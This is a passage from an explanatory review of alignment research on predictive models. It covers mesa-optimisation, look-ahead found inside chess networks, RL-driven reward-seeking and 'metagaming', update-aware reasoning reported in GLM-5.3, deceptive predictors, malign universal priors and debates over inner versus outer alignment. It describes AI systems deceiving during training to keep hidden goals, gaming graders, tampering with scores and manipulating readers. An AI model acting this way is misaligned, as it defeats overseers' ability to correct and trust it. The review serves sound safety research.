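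### Searching for the best use of its own computation

A more ordinary reason for a predictor to contain an optimiser is that its computation is limited. A model predicting what will appear on an internet forum tomorrow can't simulate the whole world in equal detail, so it has to select the people and events that matter and use its computation on those. Hubinger and colleagues think every competent predictor will probably need some machinery for this, which would make it a learned optimiser.

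An internal search over how to use computation isn't misalignment on its own, because it picks whichever use most improves the prediction, which is what the training objective rewards. A bank forecaster that examines withdrawals before the weather is working as intended, even if an internal search chose that order.

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways the search could still go wrong. The model might search over whole programs for one that solves part of the prediction problem, and find a program that pursues a goal of its own. An agent that shared its developers' aims would avoid running such a program because the result would be bad, but a pure predictor doesn't have those aims, and the program may well improve its predictions. One safeguard would be to have the model work through hard problems in written steps, so that no single pass through the network is powerful enough to search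 over programs.

A predictor could also learn the wrong boundary between itself and the world. A model that allocates its own computation might treat other computers, or people, as further resources for making predictions, and begin to rearrange the world for that purpose. Hubinger and colleagues think it would be very hard to detect a wrong boundary from behaviour, at least without misleading the model about its situation. They hope that the right boundary is the more natural one for a network to learn, or that researchers will be able to look inside the network and check which one it has learned.

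### What researchers have found inside trained networks

The clearest evidence of optimisation inside predictors comes from small transformers that learned to continue numerical sequences. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) showed how such a network can fit a model to its input without changing its own parameters.

Suppose the input contains pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and the network has to predict y for a new x. A simple method is to start with the rule y = wx, set w to zero, and take one step of gradient descent on half the squared error. With step size η, this gives

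w = η(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …).

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, w is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6. An attention layer, the part of a transformer that relates each element of the input to the others, can compute the same sum by multiplying each earlier y by how closely its x matches the new x and adding the results. The 2022 work showed that a single simplified attention layer can carry out one such step, and that trained networks contain this construction.

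The 2023 experiments by von Oswald and colleagues extended this to a procedure that runs over several layers and works well on sequences the network has not seen before. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) shows that even when training produces one step of gradient descent, the network recovers the process behind the data only if the data meet a further, stricter condition. A network can therefore learn an optimiser that does its task poorly.

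Chess networks provide evidence of something closer to planning. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. During training, one part of the network learns to predict how often that search will visit each move. That part is therefore a predictor in the sense used here, although it predicts the behaviour of a planner. Researchers run it without the search, so any look-ahead must happen within the network's layers.

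*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) reports three signs that the network looks ahead. The first came from activation patching, in which researchers run the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copy the internal values for one square from the second run into the first. If the network becomes much less likely to play the right move, it was using the information stored there. The square where the player's second move would land turned out to be unusually important. The second sign was an attention component that carries information from that later move back to the present one. The third was that a simple classifier reading the network's internal values could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

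Later work showed that the look-ahead goes further but is uneven. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces of the fifth and even the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though a classifier could identify the seventh only poorly. The effect's strength varied a lot with the type of position. Cruz also used 609 puzzles to test whether the network evaluates alternative lines of play. Disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests it had been evaluating both.

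Finding a search inside a network doesn't show that the search decides the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, checked which move the same network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, it would have chosen the right move at an earlier layer but gave a different final answer. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They included a puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's later moves more than a 50% chance once the earlier moves were on the board, so it could continue the winning line.

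The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles. In 97.0% of them, the part of the network that estimates who will win also rated the position after the right move higher. But 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour safe play. When they adjusted the network's internal values to counter this tendency, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

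The training objective didn't cause this fault, because the separate search would have put almost all its weight on the solution. Training had produced both a look-ahead procedure and a habit of caution, which sometimes overrode the look-ahead. Caution probably helped the network in ordinary games. The fault is in what the network learned, but it doesn't fit the description of a single search with a single wrong goal. It also makes a predictor harder to judge by its internal search, since the rest of the network may override what the search finds. None of these networks showed a goal beyond the sequence or the board, so they are much stronger evidence that training produces internal search than that it produces deceptive predictors.

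### What reinforcement learning changes

The simplicity argument applies to models trained only to predict, but most language models in use also go through reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues asked whether these models are still predictors. Such a model might be a predictor that behaves as if it were always asked what a very helpful assistant would write, or it might be an agent that pursues high reward.

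Reinforcement learning weakens both versions of Hubinger and colleagues' argument. In the path-dependent version, a model that only has to play a helpful assistant no longer needs the rest of its ability to predict. Training could remove everything except the assistant's planning and use that to choose the model's outputs. In the simplicity-based version, the goal takes longer to describe, because the network has to store the description of the assistant that a user's prompt would otherwise supply. In the bit count, G rises while D stays the same. Hubinger and colleagues suggest mixing ordinary text prediction into the later training, so that the model has to keep its general ability to predict. They consider this more promising if the order of learning matters, because the later training then starts with a model that is already a predictor.

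Researchers have since begun to measure which traits reinforcement learning spreads. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

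A simplified example shows why training on varied tasks could matter. Suppose a model is at first 100 times more likely to use a habit that suits its current task than to seek reward by reasoning about what will earn it. Each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that succeeds in that round. After ten rounds on one task, both weights have doubled ten times, so the habit is still 100 times more likely. If the ten rounds cover ten different tasks, the weight of each task's habit doubles only once, while that of reward-seeking doubles ten times, making it about five times as likely as the habit for any one task. This assumes that reward-seeking learned on one task carries over fully to the others, which may not happen in real models.

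*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more developed toy model. In this model, reward-seeking can dominate by the end of training however rare it is at the start, as long as training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed, and a plot of the minimum variety against initial rarity is close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

Results from real models are mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later stages of reinforcement learning made versions of OpenAI's o3 side more with whatever they believed their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. That was a small project on one model, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce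 reward-seeking that this test can detect.

A model that seeks reward resembles the loss-minimising agent in the table, since both aim at whatever the training process scores. It becomes more like the deceptive agent if it also considers what training will do to it. OpenAI has observed part of this in its own models and calls it "metagaming". By the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, some models reasoned about tests and training at such length that researchers struggled to tell whether a model believed it was in training. A model may also recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying every instruction, including dangerous ones.

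In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe "update-aware reasoning", a pattern they found while reading transcripts of ordinary tests at Apollo Research. The language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its outputs, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and it sometimes took this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted it to think this way, and the test environments didn't mention training or future models.

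A deceptive model would need to be able to consider how training will change it. A forecaster with this ability could give accurate answers throughout its training on the archive to preserve some other goal, then pursue that goal when the newspaper published its forecasts. GLM-5.3 gave no sign of doing that. In the examples, it appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared. The finding therefore makes one step of the deceptive-alignment argument more credible, but it doesn't show that any model has a contrary goal to protect.

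Højmark and Newman's best guess, based on reading many transcripts, is that the reasoning grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If so, predicting text alone didn't produce it. They want researchers to look for it throughout training, not only in the finished model, because a model that reasons this way could affect its own training before anyone runs the final tests.

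## Accurate predictors that reproduce other optimisers

A predictor's output can promote a goal even if the predictor has no goal beyond accuracy and nobody rewards it for influence. Suppose the newspaper asks a language model to continue a column by a speculator who has bet that the bank will fail. The speculator would write something that frightens depositors, so an accurate continuation would do so too. The model gains nothing from a bank run, but readers may react to its column as they would to the speculator's own.

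The speculator has only human abilities, and the newspaper knows whose column it asked for. It would be more worrying if the model imitated an AI system more capable than any human without the user knowing.

### When an AI is the likelier author

A prompt gives the model evidence about who wrote the text. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 would almost certainly have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a computer. In the same way, when a prompt describes brilliant research, an accurate predictor's output depends on which authors could have produced that research.

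Some invented numbers show how quickly the answer can change. Before reading the prompt, the predictor gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that an AI wrote the document. An AI would write a text like the one described with probability 1%, and a human would do so with probability one in a million. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the author is an AI is

(0.0001 × 0.01) / (0.0001 × 0.01 + 0.9999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.5.

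About half of the model's continuations would then imitate an AI. If the text were ten times rarer still among humans and no rarer among AIs, that share would rise to about 91%. If humans and AIs were equally likely to write the text, the share would stay at its starting value of 1 in 10,000.

The predictor can be entirely correct about its data source in this case. If the source is a set of websites over a certain period, and AI systems write on those websites, the predictor has to predict what those systems write.

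Whether this does harm depends on the imitated AI's goals. Hubinger and colleagues consider a prompt for a complete solution to AI alignment, dated one year ahead. Human researchers are unlikely to finish that quickly, so the model may assign a higher probability to a deceptive AI having published a false solution to manipulate its readers. This can happen even if no such AI appears in the training data, as long as the model assigns some probability to one existing. The model needn't be superintelligent either, since a human researcher who tried hard to do whatever a malign superintelligence would do would also be a bad source of advice. A weaker predictor would presumably manipulate people less well, but for planning purposes Hubinger and colleagues cautiously assume, without trying to prove it, that reading such an output is always fatal.

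Their evidence from a real model is slight. In tests they reported in January 2023, a version of GPT-3.5 continued an article called "The future of AI" and ended by attributing it to "an AI writer". When they moved the authorship line to the start, the model named "Sophia" instead. Developers had fine-tuned this model to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to mention AI. AI systems have since written far more of the text on the web, which raises the starting probability in the calculation.

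### Asking for human work

The most direct response is to ask only for work that people could do. Hubinger and colleagues set the limit at what a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in, say, five years. Beyond that limit, only an AI could plausibly have produced the work. They accept that their approach therefore stops working at some level of capability, but hope it would first produce enough safety research to help align stronger systems.

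They also advise against asking for more than the model can deliver, because a more ambitious prompt makes the model more likely to predict what an AI would write, without improving the answer. Developers could try a series of increasingly ambitious prompts and stop when the answers no longer improve.

Dividing a task can help too. Suppose a human would produce each half of the research with probability 1 in 1,000 and an AI with probability 10%. If the chance of an AI author starts at the same 1 in 10,000, it rises to only about 1% for each half. However, developers can't paste the first answer into the second prompt, because a large amount of finished research appearing at once would be as strong a sign of an AI author as before. The risk also accumulates over many prompts, since a hundred answers at 1% each would on average include one that imitates an AI.

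Another idea is to prompt the predictor with a description of a world in which nobody could have built a powerful AI, for example because a disaster destroyed the chip factories. Hubinger and colleagues consider a nuclear war in which enough safety researchers survive to continue their work. But such a prompt can't rule out that a powerful AI already exists and is faking the evidence of the disaster.

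Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 10 million chance that such an AI exists and would fake whatever the prompt describes. In the original calculation, that possibility would account for only about 5% of the total. Now suppose that, to rule out AI authors, the prompt also describes a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening and would prevent anyone from building a new AI. The human explanation requires both the disaster and the research to be real, so its probability falls to 1 in 100 million. The existing AI can fake both, so its probability stays the same, and it becomes the most likely author, ten times as likely as a human.

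Training only on old data would lower the probability that a powerful AI already exists, but it would leave out much useful information. Developers could instead remove AI-written text from newer data, so that the model learns that the source of its data never contains such text. Hubinger and colleagues see three problems with this. If the filter misses any AI text, the data no longer fit that rule. Even with a perfect filter, developers don't know how to control what the model infers about the way they collected its data. And a malign AI could persuade humans to write text that serves its goals.

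Humans also have goals, so predicting only humans doesn't remove every optimiser. Bengio and colleagues argue that training a model to imitate human text plausibly leads it to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Their proposed predictor would therefore learn from labelled statements. The training data would record most text as "someone claimed x", with details such as the author and date, and would use plain statements of fact only for direct measurements, executed computations, proofs and hypotheses. The speculator's column would be evidence about what the speculator wrote, and the newspaper would ask for the probability of a run instead of asking for a continuation of the text. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

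### Training text about misbehaving AI

Chat assistants raise a more ordinary version of the problem, because their instructions often identify the speaker as an AI. Before further training, a language model responds by predicting what an AI would say or do. Much of its evidence about how AIs behave comes from science fiction, news and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power.

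In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects behaviour by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality material. One model received the ordinary data. For another, they filtered out 9.3% of the web documents, removing most discussion of AI along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. Two more received the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

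The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of the scenarios but not to the other 1,503, which came from textbook material. The models chose the misaligned action at the following rates.

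| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to new scenarios. Adding bad examples raised the rate of misaligned actions by six points where the documents matched the scenarios and had no effect elsewhere. A model guessing at random would also choose the misaligned action half the time, so 51% doesn't indicate a strong preference for misbehaviour. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary web text contributes to the problem. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as negative portrayals, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

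Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same further training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary data still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about aligned AI. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, the harm could persist.

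Good examples also worked when added late in training, so developers could apply the method to an existing model. The method lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. The scenarios were short multiple-choice questions, and the researchers trained one small model per condition without the reinforcement learning that is now common. The results show that text about AI can change which action a small model picks for an AI character, but they are weaker evidence about what a large model would do over a long task.

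Tice and colleagues call the harmful effect "self-fulfilling misalignment". People write that AI systems behave badly, and a model trained on their writing then behaves that way. A forecast of a bank run fulfils itself when depositors react to the published number, but self-fulfilling misalignment doesn't require anyone to react to the model's outputs. Training on a fixed archive removes the reward for causing bank runs but doesn't protect against this effect, because the harmful text is already in the archive.

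The two senses become similar if a model concludes that it is writing the text it is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues point out that any continuation is then an accurate prediction of what the model would say. This resembles the extreme response function f(p) = p, under which every forecast comes true.

### Agents inside the universal prior

A more abstract argument concerns the general inductor, which uses a method called Solomonoff induction to average the predictions of every computable process that might have produced its data. It starts from a universal prior, which gives a program of length L bits a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. It then discards programs that don't fit the data so far.

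In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that programs containing agents might dominate this average. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) illustrates the argument with the task of predicting what somebody will type next. One program could simulate the person and their surroundings, and another could simulate the whole universe from its beginning. The second takes much longer to run, but the prior ignores running time, and the universe's initial state may be easier to describe than a person. The second program must also specify where in that universe the typing occurs, which may take many bits.

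A third kind of program simulates a different universe with simple laws, where intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants work out that people elsewhere use universal priors to make important decisions. They predict the data those people will see and write their predictions into some feature of their own universe that a short program might read as its output. The program keeps its weight as long as these predictions are accurate. When an important decision arrives, the inhabitants change the output to get the result they want. The program needs no extra bits to specify this change because the inhabitants plan it themselves.

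The argument then depends on program lengths. Suppose the honest program needs U bits for our universe and C bits to locate the data within it. The other program needs V bits for its universe and R bits to specify which feature to read. Its inhabitants also divide their efforts among many predictors, and if a share s goes to this one, that costs another S = log₂(1/s) bits. The manipulative program then outweighs the honest one by a factor of

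2^(U + C − V − R − S).

With invented values of U = V = 500, C = 300, R = 100 and S = 150, the factor is 2^50. If R is 200 instead, the same factor favours the honest program.

Xu argues that S could be small because the inhabitants can ignore predictors they don't care about. He roughly guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable version of the prior, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Concentrating on the important decisions in those universes would save 30 to 40 bits. Much of the argument depends on these fractions, which nobody has a way to measure.

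Michael Cohen (2021), in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, objected that the inhabitants can't tell which feature of their universe the program reads. He imagines a program with 80 output instructions, each with three possible settings, which leaves 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty that no amount of intelligence can reduce. Christiano replied that the inhabitants could ignore the settings they can't control and write to many of the others at once. The honest program also needs an output rule, which has to pick out one camera or dataset that nobody designed to be easy to find.

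*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) raises a different problem. No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so the inhabitants can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people using a practical approximation, but a practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is very slow. A commenter answered that influence doesn't require a full simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals the government trusts without building a copy of it. Given that answer, the argument may still hold for the ideal inductor, but the preference for fast programs makes it doubtful that a neural network would contain programs that simulate universes.

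If the honest program is L bits long, the inductor's total log loss can exceed that program's by at most L bits, however many predictions the inductor makes. Manipulative programs therefore can't keep causing errors forever. But giving the true outcome a probability of only 1% adds less than seven bits of loss, so the limit allows a few disastrous errors at important moments. The limit also applies only if an honest program describes the data, and there may be no such program if events depend on the inductor's own uncomputable forecasts.

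In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) came to take the argument more seriously because the universal prior doesn't assume that a computer inside the world is making the predictions. An honest program therefore needs extra bits to specify that its data come from a sensor attached to a predictor rather than, say, from the inside of a star. A program that simulates another universe can leave out much of this information if that universe's inhabitants are already looking for decision-makers to influence. Wyeth still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, because the other universe would need simple laws, early intelligent life, a great deal of computing power and inhabitants who care about influencing other universes. People also disagree about whether to call the problem inner or outer misalignment.

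### Predictors that expect to be in a simulation

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes a similar case without the universal prior. In his story, humanity asks an honest, superintelligent predictor whether humanity's president would approve, ten years later, of going to war with aliens or of accepting their demands. The ordinary evidence favours war. But the predictor reasons that simulating a predictor at such a moment takes little compute, so there may be millions of simulated copies for every real one. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation whose creators want to influence real predictors, and that those creators probably have values closer to the aliens'. They would show it an approving president only if humanity gave in, so it predicts approval for giving in.

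This requires the predictor to treat its source as whatever reaches its inputs, real or simulated. Hubinger and colleagues contrast this with a predictor of a fixed physical source, such as a particular camera in our world. That predictor could model the possibility of simulations without changing its predictions, because a simulated camera is not the one whose output it predicts.

Matolcsi's own reply is to weigh possibilities by what is at stake. Suppose there are a million simulated copies for each real predictor, but the real decision affects a billion times as much as a simulated one. The real case has a probability of only about one in a million but accounts for 99.9% of the stakes, so people should decide as if the situation were real. This helps people who use forecasts, but a predictor doesn't need these weights to report probabilities. For it to apply them, its designers would have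 to specify what matters.

Hubinger and colleagues say careful prompts don't help much, because anything a prompt describes could also happen in a simulation. An unlikely prompt can even raise the probability that the predictor assigns to being in a simulation. Training doesn't reward a network for modelling simulations, so it may never represent that possibility, but a network that learned a very general search over explanations would include it anyway. Hubinger and colleagues think developers would probably need to look inside the network to be confident which kind of source it had learned to predict. Matolcsi thinks the problem probably won't matter in practice in the intermediate term, since building a truthful predictor is hard for more ordinary reasons.

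## How researchers sort these failures into inner and outer

The agents inside the universal prior are hard to classify. They behave like a learned optimiser with its own goal, which suggests inner misalignment. But they arise in an idealised form of prediction, which suggests outer misalignment, because prediction itself would be the wrong objective. Much of the disagreement comes from researchers defining the two terms differently, which also affects how they classify simpler cases, including the two bank-run forecasters.

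### Four definitions

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) applies the term "inner alignment" only to learned optimisers, because only a system that searches by some criterion has a learned objective to compare with the training objective. Suppose a forecaster does no search and just follows a fixed rule that low bank reserves precede runs, and its forecasts go wrong once the government insures deposits. This isn't an inner failure in the 2019 sense, because the forecaster has no learned objective, nor is it an outer failure if the training score was sound.

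Evan Hubinger filled this gap in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), which keeps the narrow meaning of inner alignment and adds two wider terms. A model has objective robustness if the goal its behaviour suggests remains acceptable by the standard of the training objective. It has capability robustness if it pursues that goal competently in unfamiliar situations. The forecaster confused by deposit insurance lacks capability robustness rather than objective robustness, because it still behaves like a system aiming at accuracy. For a learned optimiser, inner alignment ensures objective robustness. A model with objective robustness and a good training objective tries to do what people want, but its actions are safe only if it is also competent.

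The same essay calls a training objective outer aligned at optimum if every model that performs optimally on it is aligned with what people want. A footnote defines an optimal model as one with the lowest possible loss on every data point it ever encounters, including after deployment. Hubinger holds that deception is never an outer failure, which fits this definition because a deceptive predictor that gives a worse forecast to serve another goal is not optimal.

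In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), Richard Ngo suggests sorting failures by their main cause. A failure is outer if the main cause was incorrect rewards during training, and inner if it was the training process's built-in tendency to favour some models over others. The score the objective would have given in some later situation doesn't affect the classification, because a score not used in training can't have shaped the model.

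For predictors, Hubinger and colleagues define the intended model as a pure predictor of a fixed physical source. They call a failure outer if developers have such a model and its use still leads to harm, and inner if training produced something else. They acknowledge that this is "somewhat contrary to how the terms were originally defined", because it doesn't depend on learned optimisers.

This changes the classification of the failure in the first newspaper's forecaster, which developers selected for its score on live outcomes. The score rewarded causing runs, so the failure is outer under the 2019 definition. But if the developers intended a predictor that doesn't choose forecasts for their effects, training produced the wrong kind of model, and the failure is inner under the 2023 definition.

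### Could an optimal predictor mislead anyone?

Hubinger earlier held that optimal prediction amounts to Bayesian inference on the universal prior. If that prior is malign, perfect prediction is dangerous, and the failure is one of outer misalignment. He therefore classed two safety proposals as probably outer misaligned: STEM AI, which would work only on scientific and technical problems, and microscope AI, in which people would learn from a predictor's internal knowledge. He thought imitative amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who can consult the model, was probably outer aligned.

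Lukas Finnveden disputes this in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*. Imitating a person means predicting what the person will do and then doing it, so if prediction makes the first two proposals outer misaligned, it does the same to the third. Finnveden also points out that universal priors vary with the programming language used to write the hypotheses, and that they make different predictions. If optimal means having the lowest loss on every case, the best prior leaves no room for manipulation. For example, a model that answers every science question correctly can't give a misleading answer, because that answer would be wrong.

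In practice, nobody can tell whether a model is optimal. Agents in the prior can predict all the training and test data well, then give up accuracy after deployment when it serves their goals. Finnveden compares this to gradient descent finding a deceptive learned optimiser. He classes both as inner problems because, in each case, the algorithm's built-in biases favour a power-seeking agent that predicts well until deployment.

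Rohin Shah gave a shorter argument for this classification in the comments. Solomonoff induction is a process of learning from data, while outer alignment concerns the loss at the optimum, which one can treat as the limit of infinite data. The inductor isn't malign in that limit. This fits the earlier bound on its total loss, since the average excess loss per prediction shrinks towards zero. Shah is concerned that malign agents might take over after a finite amount of data, which would make the limit irrelevant.

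Finnveden makes an exception for live forecasts that affect the outcome, because forecasts that make the world more predictable may then have the lowest loss. Sometimes only one forecast is optimal, such as the 100% chance of a run on the bank with three fixed points. In other cases several forecasts tie, as 10% and 90% did among that bank's accurate forecasts. Neither case involves agents in the prior. The definition requires every optimal model to be aligned, so one harmful forecast among those tied is enough for an outer failure.

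### What "optimal" leaves open

Abram Demski objected in the comments that prediction isn't a complete optimisation problem until somebody specifies which data the model should expect. If developers do this by choosing a prior, the objective is outer aligned only if the prior doesn't favour malign agents, so they have to solve the inner problem to solve the outer one. If they instead define the optimum by what happens in the future, prediction looks outer aligned, but almost everything difficult about it becomes part of the inner problem.

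Demski also noticed that the second choice brings back the incentives of live training even if the model is never trained live. The second newspaper's forecaster learned only from an archive, but after deployment readers react to its forecasts, so publishing 95% scores better than publishing 30%. A model with the lowest loss on everything it encounters would therefore publish 95%, and the objective fails the test. Both forecasters now count as outer failures, although training rewarded only the first for causing runs. This seems a serious weakness in the definition, at least for anyone using it to decide what to repair.

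The right answer is even harder to define for a language model, because most possible prompts have never appeared anywhere. Finnveden considers extending the training data with a universal prior, but this would bring back the malign agents. Relying on how humans would generalise might not work for a model far beyond human ability. A third option is to take the possible worlds that quantum randomness could have produced from some past moment, keep those in which researchers trained the same model on the same data, and define the right answer by the text they left out of training. Finnveden thinks this mostly works but finds it contrived.

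Finnveden also wants an optimal model to act as if it isn't in a simulation whenever it isn't in one, which would make the simulation problem an inner misalignment problem too. A commenter objected that a model can't tell whether it is in a simulation, so it would have to assume something that might be false. Finnveden replied that the definition only describes unrealistically competent prediction, and that the dispute was largely about words.

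The classification also depends on whether an optimal model minimises its loss on each question or its total loss over time. Suppose an answer adds 0.25 to the loss now but leads to ten easier questions, each with a loss 0.05 lower. The total loss falls by 0.25, so a model that minimises total loss would give that answer, while one that minimises its loss on each question would not. Finnveden prefers the per-question standard because he expects ordinary supervised learning to push models away from such answers. Shah tentatively agreed for plain gradient descent, but thought that an outer loop for tuning the training settings could push models towards them.

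Krueger and colleagues treat the choice of learning algorithm as part of the specification, along with the loss. On that view, developers who add a tuning loop change what they are asking for, even if the loss function stays the same. They therefore class the failure that resulted when they added population-based training to their simple learners as outer.

### Faults in what people asked for

Some researchers would count even the universal-prior problem as outer, arguing that an objective has no definite meaning apart from the data or prior it applies to. If a programmer accidentally swaps "run" and "no run" in the loss formula, the trained forecaster will swap the probabilities of the two outcomes. Swapping the labels in the archive instead would produce exactly the same forecaster, so it seems arbitrary to call only the first mistake a bad objective.

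The same argument applies when a predictor has to forecast the behaviour of somebody who wants to manipulate its users. A useful forecast depends on what this person will do, so the person can influence the users by choosing how to behave. It is unclear what the users should want from the predictor, so a training process that found the best possible model wouldn't solve their problem. Self-fulfilling prophecies are a simpler example, since more than one forecast could prove accurate and asking for accuracy doesn't specify which one people want. On this view, the only separate inner problem is that training may search imperfectly, and a harmful agent may exploit the search's mistakes.

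Others reply that a failure can be both inner and outer. They also see a reason to keep the prior separate from the rest of the objective. One can usually judge a prior by its average error, but here the concern is a rare, catastrophic error, and it helps to think about which agents the prior favours. Both sides agree that the prior needs fixing, so they disagree mostly about what to call the problem.

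*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* (Leong, 2024) shows why the choice between inner and outer feels arbitrary for narrow systems. Its example is an AI rewarded for correct answers that kidnaps people and forces them to ask easy questions. The failure seems outer because the reward didn't penalise kidnapping. But it also seems inner, because the reward was reasonable for answering questions and one might expect good training to keep the system within that task. Leong proposes deciding beforehand what the reward has to cover and what the rest of training has to ensure. For example, a newspaper could decide that its predictor's score only has to measure accuracy and that the rest of training must prevent the predictor from influencing outcomes.

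A commenter added that people use the terms "inner" and "outer" both for threats and for parts of a safety plan. Somebody can worry that a model will have bad goals without planning to correct them. AI control research, for instance, aims to prevent such a model from causing a catastrophe without first solving inner alignment.

### Turner's case against the split

Alex Turner argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) that researchers should usually drop the distinction. He criticises the plan of writing an objective that captures what developers want, then training a model to pursue only that objective. A model that pursues a high score has a reason to look for mistakes in the scoring. If it can affect the physical process that produces the score, it may score highest by tampering with it.

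Turner also denies that a loss function has to represent the intended goal. He compares it to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs might first reward it for lifting its front paws, even though that movement isn't the goal. Turner judges a loss function by how each update changes the network and how the changed network then behaves in new situations.

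His third argument is about people, whose values developed partly through the brain's reward system. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to get more reward. Turner infers that human values came from what the usual terminology would call inner alignment failures, so a plan that rules out all such failures also rules out the only known way human values have formed.

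The essay applies this to GPT-3, a language model whose training rewarded only accurate text prediction. Turner quotes his collaborator Quintin Pope, who pointed out that one can prompt GPT-3 to select difficult examples for its own future training. A system whose goal was to minimise its prediction error would avoid doing that. GPT-3 therefore isn't inner aligned to its training objective in the strict sense, and there is no obvious reason to want it to be.

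This objection is weaker against the 2023 definition, because Hubinger and colleagues want a model that predicts the world and treat a model that minimises its own loss as a different kind of system. Hubinger had also come to see a similar assumption as the biggest mistake in the original terminology. In a passage Turner quotes, he says the terminology rests on the idea that developers should find an aligned loss function and then build a model that optimises it.

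In Turner's essay, an imagined defender of the distinction replies that developers control reward functions much better than they control what a model learns to value. Turner accepts this but doesn't think it makes the reward function the right thing to analyse. He agrees that the usual approach works for chess, where a program has access to the whole board and can check who has won. Some readers accepted his account of training but concluded that it makes alignment harder, because developers have even less control over the result. Others argued that scoring errors during training would still affect what the model learned, so the quality of the score matters.

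Results on live forecasts support Turner's point about updates. Ordinary gradient descent returned to the honest forecast even though an exaggerated one scored higher, so knowing which model would score best was not enough to predict what training would produce. But a policy-gradient method does lead to the highest-scoring report, so the score still helps predict the result if one knows how the algorithm uses it. Turner's worry about gaming the score applies less to archived cases, where a predictor's answer can't change the outcome and can be checked with simple arithmetic.

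### The verdicts compared

The table applies four definitions to the main ways a predictor can fail. Many entries apply a definition to a case that the definition's source doesn't discuss.

| How the failure arises | *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Outer aligned at optimum | Hubinger and colleagues (2023) | Ngo's main cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection on live scores favours forecasts that cause runs | Outer | Outer | Inner, if developers wanted a predictor that doesn't seek influence | Outer |
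| Archive training produces a search that causes runs after deployment | Inner | Outer, if deployed forecasts count towards the optimum | Inner | Inner |
| A deceptive model predicts well until deployment | Inner | Inner | Inner | Inner |
| Agents in the universal prior manipulate an ideal inductor | Unclear, since training did not produce a learned optimiser | Inner for Finnveden, outer in Hubinger's earlier view | Inner | Inner |
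| A tuning loop favours models that sacrifice accuracy now for easier questions later | Outer if the loop is part of the objective, otherwise neither | Outer only if optimal means lowest total loss | Inner | Outer |
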